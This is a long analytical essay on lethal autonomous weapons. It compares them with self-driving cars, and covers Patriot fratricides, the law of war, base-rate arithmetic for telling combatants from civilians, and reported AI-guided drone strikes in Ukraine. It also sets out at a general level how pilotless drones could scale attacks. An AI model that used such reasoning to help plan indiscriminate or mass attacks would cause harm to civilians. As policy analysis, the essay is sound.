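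Retraining can be quick. Zvook is a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft and drones by their sound. Gathering enough recordings of a new type of drone takes about a week, and Zvook's developers then update all the sensors remotely. Ukrainian companies also keep their models small so they can retrain them on modest amounts of data. Inside GNSS reports that DARPA cut the time to adapt an off-road driving model to new terrain from weeks to about a day.

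A simple model shows what a delay of this length costs. Suppose the enemy introduces a new disguise every T days and developers need R days to respond. The software is then out of date for a fraction R/T of the time, as long as R is smaller than T. If its hit rate is h when it is up to date and s when it is not, then:

average hit rate = h − (R/T) × (h − s)

If the enemy changes disguise every 30 days and the software takes a week to update, a weapon with a hit rate of 80 percent when its software is current and 20 percent when it is out of date will average 66 percent. By Russell's standard, that is still a useful weapon. But if the enemy changes disguise every week, the software is always out of date and the hit rate stays at 20 percent.

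The same formula gives a worse result for wrongful engagements. If the software is out of date for one week a month, and makes wrongful engagements in 0.1 percent of attacks when it is up to date and 5 percent when it is not, the average is 1.24 percent. That is about twelve times the rate its developers would report from a test on recent data, and most of the wrongful engagements would happen in the week when the software is out of date.

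After each update, earlier test results may also no longer apply. An army can quickly repeat the few trials needed to test whether the weapon hits its targets. But showing a wrongful engagement rate below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 trials without a wrongful engagement, and repeating those would probably take longer than the enemy needs to change disguise again.

### Defences that fire by themselves

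Some of the most automated weapons are designed to protect people. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service since 1980, can find an incoming missile, track it and fire without an operator's approval. Engineers built it long before companies could offer rides in driverless cars.

Ukraine has automated much of the process of shooting down Shaheds, the long-range drones Russia uses to attack Ukrainian cities. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that in a 2026 combat trial over the Kharkiv region, an interceptor drone destroyed a Shahed with 95 percent of the engagement automated, from launch to impact (Euromaidan Press, *One click from operator*). The operator selects the target with one click, the interceptor flies towards it, and software recognises the Shahed and steers the final approach. The manufacturer went from a prototype to this interception in less than a year.

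The 95 percent is the share of the work the software does, not how often it succeeds. The interceptor is not an autonomous weapon system, because a person picks the target. That last click is left to a person because somebody wants it that way, but software could probably make the choice fairly well in this setting. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in 2022, so an object flying towards a Ukrainian city at the speed of a Shahed is very unlikely to be harmless.

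Speed gives defenders a further reason to automate. Russia's newer jet-powered drones reach 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, so they cover up to 10 kilometres in the minute a person might spend checking a screen. The sky contains few obstacles and bystanders, but defenders still face an opponent who adapts. Russia has put jammers on some of its drones to stop the cheaper interceptors.

The table compares systems by purpose and setting.

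| Purpose | Air or open water, few bystanders | Streets or broken ground |
|---|---|---|
| To protect people | Ships' guns and interceptor drones: software does most or all of the work | Robotaxis: no driver, but only in mapped areas. Rescue robots: mostly remote control |
| To destroy something | Long-range drones: some find and hit an oil tank without a pilot | Armed ground robots: mostly remote control |

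Automation has gone far in open settings, whether the aim is to protect or to destroy. On the ground, self-driving cars, which must not hurt anyone, are more automated than armed robots. Waymo has had far more money and many more years, which explains part of the gap, but the result is still the opposite of what we would expect if killing were simply easier to automate than safe operation.

Russell could answer that an interceptor belongs with the weapons because it protects people by hitting something. This is a fair point about the task, since the interceptor needs only one success and can crash afterwards. But error tolerance doesn't explain why navies could automate these guns, because a ship's crew can't tolerate a missed missile the way an attacker can tolerate a missed truck. The job was feasible because the setting was nearly empty and the target flew straight at the gun.

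### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defenses sometimes have to operate with friendly aircraft in the sky. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their crews.

On 24 March a battery's software misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The equipment that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves should have prevented an attack, but it failed. A Pentagon task force later wrote that its poor performance was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had shown the same problem. The battery needed a person's approval to fire, and the operator gave it after accepting the software's identification. An Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

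These were meant to be three separate safeguards. If, for illustration, each failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all three would fail together one time in 1,000. But an operator who always accepts what the screen shows adds no protection when the screen is wrong, so the failure rate would be one in 100. A person who approves every shot may therefore add much less safety than it appears.

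After the first accident, the Army kept its batteries on standby to stop them firing automatically. On 2 April one of them displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because the Army had arranged its radars in an unusual way and they interfered with each other. The operator, who either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode, switched it to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, and it fired at once. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, and investigators never established why. Scharre suggests that the interceptor's seeker may have picked up the jet because it was nearby.

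The two accidents made up 18 percent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, although with so few engagements the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. The coalition flew 41,000 flights, so there was one accident for every 20,500. The task force instead counted the times a battery observed a friendly aircraft, potentially millions with 60 batteries in the field. Even if the chance of a wrongful engagement were one in a million each time, a million observations would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one.

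Like a car on a busy street, a Patriot missile system in busy airspace has to get through an enormous number of encounters without harming anyone, so even a very low failure rate per encounter may not be enough. The same system would be far safer if the sky held only enemy missiles.

### Accidents that testing does not reveal

Scharre sees the shootdowns as examples of what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents. These happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and are so tightly coupled that one failure quickly causes the next. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, moisture from a leaky seal shut down two pumps, a valve in the backup system was closed when it should have been open, and a repair tag covered the light that would have warned the staff. Each fault was minor and preventable, but nobody had foreseen the combination. The operators took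 more than two hours to discover that another valve was stuck.

Scharre argues that testing cannot remove this risk because a complex system has too many possible combinations to try. An opponent increases the risk. Everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, whereas an enemy may hack a weapon, feed it false data or exploit its predictable reactions. The two sides' weapons can also interact in ways that neither expects, and no army can test for that in advance because the enemy will not provide its weapons for the test.

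His example from outside war is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices fell nearly 10 percent within minutes. Experts still dispute the cause, but automated trading at least made the fall worse. Regulators responded with rules that stop trading when prices drop too fast, but no regulator can halt both sides in a war.

Scharre's claim that accidents are inevitable "over a long enough time horizon" is weaker than it sounds, because it gives no accident rate and is true of almost any machine that can fail. He accepts that nuclear power and air travel have become much safer, and the Army has corrected the faults behind both Patriot accidents. His argument is more useful as a warning about estimates based on tests, since a weapon's record may look excellent only because the tests did not include an unusual radar arrangement or a new enemy tactic.

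People cause such accidents too. An operator approved the shot at the Tornado, and another switched the second battery to "ready". The day after the Tornado was shot down, the pilot of an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked onto his aircraft. Scharre doesn't deny this, and notes that human drivers kill more than 30,000 people a year in the United States.

But full automation would not have saved either aircraft, because the software itself misidentified the Tornado and produced the false missile track. People ended the shooting by halting the batteries once something had clearly gone wrong. Scharre thinks the failure behind the Tornado's loss would probably have recurred if they had not. A software fault can also spread further than one operator's mistake, because it is present in every battery that runs the same version. A fully autonomous weapon could keep attacking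 the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

So even if software made fewer mistakes per engagement than people do, it could still cause more harm if nobody could stop it in time. Stopping a defensive weapon is also dangerous, because a Patriot on standby can't shoot down incoming missiles. The operator in the second accident had only moments to choose between that risk and the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft.

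## Telling lawful targets from everyone else

The Patriot crews in Iraq mainly had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. On the ground, most of the people in a weapon's view may belong to neither army, and the law of war also forbids attacks on some enemy soldiers. How hard it is to automate lawful killing depends largely on whether software can identify the people an army may legally attack.

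### What the law requires

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I, which expanded the Geneva Conventions in 1977. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Four sets of rules matter most for autonomous weapons:

- Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. If there is doubt about whether somebody is a civilian, attackers must presume that they are.
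- Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects it to cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. The harm includes indirect effects that the attacker can foresee.
- Precautions are steps that attackers have to take to protect civilians. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one.
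- Soldiers who are surrendering, or too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves, are *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and nobody may attack them. Commanders also may not fight on the basis that there will be no survivors, which lawyers call denying quarter.

A soldier with a rifle can apply these rules to the person in front of him, but someone who launches an autonomous weapon doesn't know whom it will attack, or exactly when and where. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) argues that each attack therefore begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, that person has to make sure beforehand that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in its area and for as long as it stays active. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins.

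On this reading, a person launches an indiscriminate attack if they activate a weapon against enemy troop carriers when they could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to set it off. The length of the mission then matters a great deal, because a target's status can change after the weapon is activated. It rarely will during terminal guidance, which usually lasts less than a minute, but a Harpy may circle for six hours.

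### Why a tank is easier to classify than a person

A tank is a military objective by nature, and it will almost always still be one when the weapon arrives. Sensors can measure most of what distinguishes it, such as its shape and heat. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that reacts to the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of one type of enemy submarine, and so is unlikely to attack a merchant ship.

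Other objects, like the bus described earlier, are lawful targets only for a time. The ICRC also mentions a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross and a hotel where troops are staying. The hotel looks the same after the troops leave.

The ICRC warns that a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. This is a concern for Ukraine's Hornets, which attack supply trucks far behind the front. An operator who approves each strike can look for signs of who is using the truck, which software that chooses targets by shape alone would miss.

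Recognising a tank is not foolproof either. Both armies in Ukraine use Soviet-designed tanks, so the shape doesn't show which side a tank is on. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, shows how image-recognition software failed on a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine when they appeared in unusual positions. Vehicles in such positions are rare on the road, but Cummings points out that they are typical of a battlefield. Even a correctly identified tank may be an unlawful target if it stands beside a full block of flats, because an attack could cause disproportionate harm.

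People are hard to classify because their status depends on what they are doing and sometimes on why. The ICRC describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he does it for personal gain, he keeps his protection from attack, but if he does it to help the other side, soldiers may lawfully attack him during the theft. A camera might record the same actions in both cases.

Surrender is often ambiguous too, and there is no single agreed way to do it. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it only as a request to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier laying down his weapon and raising his hands may look much like one lifting his weapon to fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy to get medical care. The surrendering or wounded soldier could have been a lawful target a few seconds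 earlier.

### What 95 percent accuracy means in a crowd

Software that rarely makes a mistake about any one person can still be wrong about half the people it flags as combatants. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has 50 combatants, and the software flags 95 percent of the combatants (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95 percent of the civilians (its specificity). On average, it would flag as many civilians as combatants, because the town has 19 times as many civilians.

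On average, the weapon flags 95 percent of the 50 combatants, or 47.5 people. It also flags 5 percent of the 950 civilians, which is another 47.5 people. If it attacked everyone it flagged, half of its victims would therefore be civilians.

In general, if b is the share of combatants among the people present, s is the sensitivity and t is the specificity, then:

share of flagged people who are combatants = s × b / [s × b + (1 − t) × (1 − b)]

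The table shows how the result changes with the number of combatants, using the same software each time.

| Combatants among 1,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.75 | 49.75 | 91% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 950 | 902.5 | 2.5 | 0.3% |

When nearly everyone present is a combatant, almost every strike hits a combatant, even though the software is no better at recognising civilians. It still has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging each of the 50 civilians, the same as in the town.

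The table also shows how a test can mislead. If developers test the software on equal numbers of soldiers and civilians, 5 percent of the people it flags will be civilians. An army that expects the same result in the town will underestimate that share by a factor of ten. The commander may not know what share of the people there are combatants, and it can change overnight as fighters leave or families return.

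A commander who requires 99 percent certainty before the weapon fires, as in the earlier example, would need much better software in this town. With 95 percent sensitivity, the software could wrongly flag at most about one civilian in 1,980, a specificity of 99.95 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that it meets this standard, testers would have to try it on about 5,900 civilians without a false alarm.

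One way to reduce false alarms is to make the software check twice and attack only if both checks identify a combatant. If the errors were independent, the software would flag 45.1 combatants and 2.4 civilians, so 5 percent of those flagged would be civilians. But the errors usually won't be independent. A farmer with a long tool over his shoulder may look like a rifleman from every angle, so a second look with the same camera would probably produce the same mistake.

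### The wounded on an empty front

Armies sometimes fight in places that almost all civilians have left. The software is less likely to attack a civilian there, but it still has to recognise soldiers who are out of the fight, and the weapons' attacks increase the number of such soldiers.

Suppose 20 soldiers hold a trench, and a first wave of drones kills four and leaves six too badly wounded to defend themselves. Attacking those six again would be unlawful. If a second wave picks targets among the 16 survivors by uniform alone, 37.5 percent of its strikes would be unlawful on average, even if the software identifies every uniform correctly.

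This is another problem with Russell's advice to send three weapons instead of one. The extra weapons help against a tank, but against a group of soldiers they may arrive when many are already wounded or surrendering. The ICRC argues that using weapons that can't recognise such people may amount to denying quarter, particularly in swarms or other large-scale attacks, because the weapons could strike the wounded repeatedly and leave no survivors.

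### Whether machines could judge better than soldiers

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, argued in the early 2010s that robots couldn't tell lawful targets from everyone else. In *Killing Made Easy*, he wrote that a programmer could tell a robot not to shoot civilians only if there were a precise definition of "civilian". But the Geneva Conventions require common sense, and Additional Protocol I mostly defines civilians as people who are not combatants. Even with a good definition, Sharkey thought, sensors could detect little more than that something was human. His examples included children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead.

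Some of this is out of date. Sharkey wrote that face recognition did not work well on moving people, but in 2015 Russell said that software had matched humans at recognising faces. Modern software also learns from labelled examples, so it doesn't need a written definition. Robotaxis, for example, detect pedestrians well without having been given an exact definition of one.

But somebody has to label the examples correctly, and that is much easier when the software is learning to spot pedestrians than when it is learning to spot lawful targets. Anyone can see whether a picture contains a person on foot. Whether a man with stolen weapons was taking part in the war may depend on facts the picture doesn't show, and in those cases more footage wouldn't teach the software the right answer. Sharkey's stronger point, which Docherty also makes, is about the difficulty of gauging people's intentions.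 Sharkey allowed that the difficulty might be much smaller in a conventional war in which every enemy combatant wore a clearly marked uniform.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument on the other side in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He compared robots with human soldiers rather than with a perfect standard, and soldiers sometimes shoot out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until the situation is clearer, or even until somebody shoots at it. Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against the law of war and blocks any that would break it.

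*Warfare* (2026), an overview of autonomous weapons, cites research in which up to 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. This supports Arkin's low opinion of human conduct in war, and a machine that records everything might make abuses harder to hide. But the research is about reporting crimes and doesn't show how often troops mistake civilians for combatants.

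Arkin's best idea is for the robot to wait until someone shoots at it, which avoids the base-rate problem. In a town with 50 combatants among 1,000 people, almost everyone who fires at the robot will be a combatant. But the army would miss most of the other combatants, who would soon learn to hold their fire. A small drone with a few minutes of battery life also couldn't wait long. The ethical governor has a more basic limitation, since it can block an attack on a civilian only if other software has already recognised the person as a civilian.

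Lack of fear is also a weaker argument for autonomy than it seems, because a remote drone pilot isn't in danger either. Technology and Society gives other reasons for drone crews' mistakes, including decision biases and too much information to take in quickly. An autonomous weapon would have to do better than these crews, and lack of fear alone wouldn't ensure that.

Human emotions can also save lives. Sharkey reports an estimate by the army historian S. L. A. Marshall that only 15 to 20 percent of American riflemen in the Second World War were able or willing to fire. Critics have attacked Marshall's methods, but other historians agree that many soldiers are reluctant to kill. The people they spare include lawful targets and presumably some who are not. A weapon without fear would also lack this reluctance.

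Arkin's comparison is reasonable in principle, but the data to test it are missing. Armies don't normally record how many civilians their soldiers saw and correctly left alone, so there is no human rate of wrongful engagements per encounter. Waymo can compare its cars with millions of human drivers because police reports and mileage figures exist.

### Which targets could be safe to automate

Cummings would allow some autonomous weapons now and exclude others until they are proven. In Technology and Society, she explains this distinction by comparing two accidents. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign in Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over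 northern Iraq after their pilots mistook them for Iraqi aircraft. All 26 people on board died, and one investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

The warehouse didn't move, and analysts had time to study it. Cummings thinks machines already handle targets like this better than pilots do. She points to the Tomahawk cruise missile, which can fly more than 1,000 miles and strike with an accuracy of about a metre by comparing the ground with stored maps. The helicopters were moving and unexpected, and the pilots had to identify them quickly. She would keep humans in control for targets of this kind, because humans still recognise targets more consistently than machine-learning software does.

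She proposes that commanders certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. The weapon's makers and buyers would have to show through rigorous tests that it identifies targets better than people do in similar circumstances. She argues that if a machine ever passed that test for moving targets, armies would be obliged to use it.

Certifying the weapon would not have prevented the embassy bombing, because the bomb went where people had told it to go and they had chosen the wrong target. A person also chooses the Tomahawk's target, so the missile is not an autonomous weapon system. Most of the targets that Cummings is happy to automate don't require the software to choose anything.

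The ICRC would instead allow autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, including ones that move, with restrictions on area, duration and scale. In August 2026 it proposed treaty wording to ban any weapon that the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" can trigger. Similar wording appears in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The UN experts' draft contained neither this ban nor the limit to objects that are military by nature. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, renewed the call for a ban.

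Cummings would therefore let a sufficiently good machine attack people one day, but the ICRC would not. One of the ICRC's reasons doesn't depend on how good the software becomes. Its public guide to military AI says that armed forces could in theory have used landmines lawfully but overwhelmingly did not, so the ICRC considers an outright ban more practical than detailed rules. It also objects on ethical grounds to machines making life-and-death decisions.

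The ICRC also holds that nobody can lawfully use a weapon whose output they can't understand, predict or explain, because that would amount to firing blindly. Taken strictly, this would rule out most weapons that choose targets with neural networks, even very accurate ones. Robotaxis also use neural networks that nobody fully understands, and regulators let them drive partly because their crash record is good. An army might argue that a long record of correct decisions should count in the same way, but it would first need to have such a record.

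This dispute about accuracy bears directly on whether lawful weapons are easier to build than safe cars, though Russell, who worries more about mass attacks, regards it as a distraction. He thinks machines could probably distinguish combatants from civilians "in most situations", but even then a very high share of the victims could be civilians, as in the town, where the software was right about 95 percent of the people.

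### What the tests in Ukraine measured

By 2026 Ukrainian companies were testing drones that pick out people. Maria Varenikova of The New York Times attended a test by the drone maker SkyFall in a forest clearing in central Ukraine, and JL (2026) reposted her report in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*. SkyFall team members walked around pretending to be Russians. The software found one with the call sign Forest, locked onto him and waited for the pilot to order a strike or call it off. In another part of the exercise, the pilot marked points near a moving minivan and the software shifted its aim onto the vehicle.

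This shows that the software can find a person among trees. It provides very little evidence about distinction, because the people in the clearing were all supposed to be Russians. A test of distinction would also have needed Ukrainian soldiers, farmers and people trying to surrender, and a count of how many the software wrongly selected.

No one has published false-identification rates for SkyFall's system or for any other people-targeting drone in Ukraine. According to JL, the need for human confirmation is now an ethical limitation rather than a technological one, but telling friendly forces from enemy combatants "remains a major challenge". The second claim weakens the first, because if the software often confuses the two armies, there is also a strong technical reason to keep human confirmation.

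Another test may already have killed people without human approval. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a claim by Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy about a trial near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly cut their radio links in what their users called "Terminator mode", searched for targets with onboard software and killed Russian soldiers. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the story. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* reports that military officials maintain that people still make the decisions about lethal force.

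If the story is true, software could already find and kill soldiers in 2024, at least in a heavily contested area where few civilians remained. This would be good evidence for Russell's claim about hitting people. It would also mean that practice has moved beyond what the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes, which is that armed forces generally use these weapons only against military objects and mostly where there are no civilians.

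But the report gives no count of the people the drones passed over or attacked by mistake, and the army might not have one either. Small Wars Journal points out that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to check afterwards whether an attack was lawful.

### Compared with driving

A weapon that attacks people has to detect them as reliably as a self-driving car does, and then decide which of them it may kill, often while people are trying to conceal the evidence it needs. The car doesn't have to make that second decision, because it should avoid a soldier, a child and a thief with a rifle in the same way. If it isn't sure whether a shape is a person, it can usually slow down and treat it as one.

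The weapon has some advantages over the car. It can hold fire on a doubtful target at little risk to anyone except its own side, and it may not need such a low error rate. Even if Waymo's cars had passed only one pedestrian per mile, and each of their injury crashes had injured a pedestrian, they would have hurt one in 1.5 million of the pedestrians they passed. The commander who requires 99 percent certainty in the town could accept software that wrongly flags one civilian in 1,980, a rate about 760 times as high. Many people would find that standard far too low, but engineers could meet it more easily if the two tasks were otherwise the same.

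Developers can detect a self-driving car's mistakes much more easily than an autonomous weapon's. People usually notice a crash, and the company can study the recording and correct the software. After a drone strike behind enemy lines, the army may never learn whether the person killed was a soldier, a civilian, or a soldier about to surrender. Without that information, it can't measure the error rate or train the software on the right answer.

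For these reasons, lawfully killing people in an inhabited town is probably harder to automate than driving safely through it. Robotaxis already drive in towns, but no one has shown that an autonomous weapon can kill lawfully in one. The difference in difficulty is largest when fighters wear ordinary clothes, make up a small share of the population and move among civilians, and when the weapon searches for a long time after launch.

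On a stretch of front that civilians have left, the task may be easier than driving if the enemy wears uniforms, the weapon searches a small area for a few minutes, and the army is willing to let most doubtful targets escape. Even there, the weapon has to recognise surrender and serious wounds, and the tests in Ukraine provide no evidence that it can. Attacking tanks in the same area avoids most of that problem, and is probably the form of lawful killing that best fits Russell's comparison.

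## Attackers who accept hitting anyone

An attacker who doesn't care whom a weapon kills doesn't need software that can tell a soldier from a farmer or recognize that somebody is surrendering. That removes most of what makes lawful killing hard to automate. Russell worries most about this kind of attacker, and the asymmetry claim is strongest in this case.

### What AI adds to a landmine

Armies automated indiscriminate killing long before they had computers. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, points out in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in one sense, since it goes off when somebody steps on it. A mine doesn't have to recognise anything, and the soldiers who laid it may have left years earlier.

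Unlike the software in the town of 1,000 people, a mine explodes under anyone who steps on it, so its sensitivity is 100 percent and its specificity is 0. The share of combatants among its victims therefore equals b, the share of combatants among the people who walk there. If 5 percent of the people who cross a field are combatants, 95 percent of the victims will be civilians on average. An army can influence b only by choosing where to lay the mines and by keeping civilians away. The mines still work after the fighting moves on and farmers return, when b falls to zero.

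The main limitation of a mine, for an attacker, is that victims have to come to it. A drone can fly to where people are, and software can search the camera's view for them and choose what to attack. Jean-Marc Rickli, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, told the news agency AFP that AI-enhanced drones can select targets that nobody chose beforehand and adapt to their surroundings.

An attacker who accepts hitting anyone needs software that can tell people or vehicles from bushes, but it doesn't have to tell one person from another. Under the earlier rule for when to fire, the threshold is zero for an attacker who gives no weight to mistaken attacks, but even this attacker wastes a drone if it dives on a bush.

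Armies can also kill indiscriminately at a distance without AI, by shelling a city. The asymmetry claim is therefore true but not very interesting for the least selective attackers, who have had suitable weapons for centuries. Whether AI would let them kill more people, or do it with fewer helpers, matters more. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) mentions experts who think AI could even make weapons safer than shells and unguided bombs, which fall without any check on what they will hit. That benefit depends on the attacker wanting to spare some people.

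### The Kargu-2 in Libya

For several years, the best-known candidate for the first autonomous attack on people was in Libya. In March 2020, forces of the UN-recognised government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts reported a year later that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel added that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

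Many news reports described this as the first time a machine had hunted people by itself. Critics replied that the panel had described what the Kargu-2 could do, without showing that anyone had used it that way in Libya. "Remotely engaged" may suggest that somebody was at the controls, and the passage doesn't say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. Those who believed the news reports could point to STM's advertising. Shortly before the panel reported, Russell had noted in the Future of Life Institute discussion that the company was offering face recognition and "human targeting". But an advertisement is weak evidence about a particular battle, and Turkey later denied that the drone had ever been autonomous. The episode shows only that such a weapon may have attacked people in 2020.

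The Ukrainian trial near Chasiv Yar in 2024 is a clearer example, if it happened as the drone developer described. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the ten drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. If those deaths were the only hits and each took one drone, the success rate was 20 percent, but the drones may also have hit equipment. With only ten drones, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent, so the trial can't confirm or refute Russell's "even 50 percent".

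### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is the Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. A small Molniya drone, which looks like a model aeroplane, was heading for a petrol station when it crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone had failed to get round a building near the station.

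Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer, who was reporting for The New York Times, that they thought Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station and that it stayed on course by comparing the ground with stored images. They believed its software was supposed to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, once the drone was near the station.

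Reporters could check part of this because Ukrainian officials showed them two other drones that had failed to explode, each containing an Nvidia minicomputer. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. The minicomputer costs a few hundred dollars, and although Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia, resellers offer it widely. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, although Ukrainian investigators say they examined it.

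The rest of the case for autonomy comes from Ukrainian officials. They say that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that the one that killed three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. If so, nobody was steering it, but it might not have chosen its own target. Cruise missiles also fly without a pilot and don't choose theirs, and the Russians might have installed the minicomputer only for navigation. Kateryna Bondar called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but the code is better evidence. Officials say the module was not encrypted, so they could read the code and see which types of object the software was trained to recognise and attack.

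The code and the programmed destination suggest that the drone was aiming at propane tanks. But it hit a wall first, so the crash doesn't show which object the software had selected, or whether it had selected one yet.

Bondar described the strike as the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians. People chose the city, the petrol station and the type of object, and three people died because the drone missed. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the drone picked out its victims, though readers could easily take that meaning from Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, which described the deaths as occurring "without a human in the loop". If the account is right, the drone was still an autonomous weapon system, because nobody could intervene while its software selected the final target.

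Local air defence officials say Russia has been testing these drones on military recruitment centres and on fuel pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations. Nobody has explained why it chose petrol stations, but an army that tests unfinished weapons on them in an inhabited city is clearly willing to risk killing civilians.

The strike supports Russell because the computer was cheap and commercially available, and because the drone killed three people even though it failed. For an attacker who accepts hitting anyone, a miss in a crowded place can be as deadly as a hit, so the required hit rate may be even lower than Russell's 50 percent. But the drone failed to get past an obstacle, which robotaxis do routinely. Flying is easy to automate well above the rooftops but much harder between buildings.

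Mykhailo Fedorov, by then Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets on their own. By late August, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from attacks by these systems.

### Attacks limited by hardware

Russell's greatest fear is that autonomous weapons could kill on a large scale. He told Crowder that Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each of them, and it can add capacity by buying more hardware. "It's the same with death," he said. In the Future of Life Institute discussion, he imagined an attacker who buys a couple of hundred thousand Kargu drones and wipes out a city or an ethnic group. He calls such weapons scalable and argues that this makes them weapons of mass destruction.

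The argument is easy to write down. Suppose an attacker has D drones and P pilots, and each pilot can fly k attacks a day:

attacks per day with pilots = D or P × k, whichever is smaller

attacks per day without pilots = D

With 500 pilots who each fly ten attacks a day, the attacker can make at most 5,000 attacks a day, however many drones are available. Using 200,000 drones would take 40 days, and most people would have fled or taken cover long before then. If the drones need no pilots, the attack is limited only by the number of drones and by how many of them people can transport, prepare and launch. Russell had heard that a large military drone can need up to 15 people, although small ones need far fewer.

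In the same discussion, Kallenborn explained why one person can't simply supervise more drones. A security guard may be able to watch 50 screens of empty hallways, but in a battle things keep moving and the enemy is trying to hide. An attacker who wants to massacre a city with piloted drones also has to persuade hundreds or thousands of people to take part, and some might refuse or warn others.

Ukraine's experience shows that the need for pilots limits an army less than Russell's argument implies. Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, more than 5,000 a day, almost all intended for human pilots. A state at war can train thousands of pilots. Russell's argument applies better to an attacker who doesn't have that many pilots, or who wants to launch all their drones at once.

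Russell conceded to Crowder that a small group would gain little from autonomy. Anyone with a few dozen drones "may as well have human pilots", he said, because people would be more effective for now. Autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands of drones.

That was in 2017, and the war in Ukraine has since created reasons for autonomy that don't depend on the number of drones. The main one is jamming, which made terminal guidance attractive even for a single drone. Another, according to Kramer, is that drone pilots have become prime targets. Russell told Harter and Whittell, two journalists at The New European, that autonomous swarms would be "unattributable", which could appeal to an attacker of any size. His concession may therefore be too broad, although it still describes what most drone users do.

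### The argument over "Slaughterbots"

The attackers in Russell's film *Slaughterbots* choose whom they kill. According to War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones*, their drones enter British university lecture halls and kill people who had shared certain political posts. The software has to recognise individuals, which is harder than hitting whoever is there. The task is still easier than lawful killing because the attackers can accept mistakes.

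Paul Scharre criticised the film *Slaughterbots* in an IEEE Spectrum article in December 2017. He thought it worked as propaganda but was "very much science fiction", according to *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), an extract published by his think tank, the Center for New American Security. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he rejected: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defences exist, that governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

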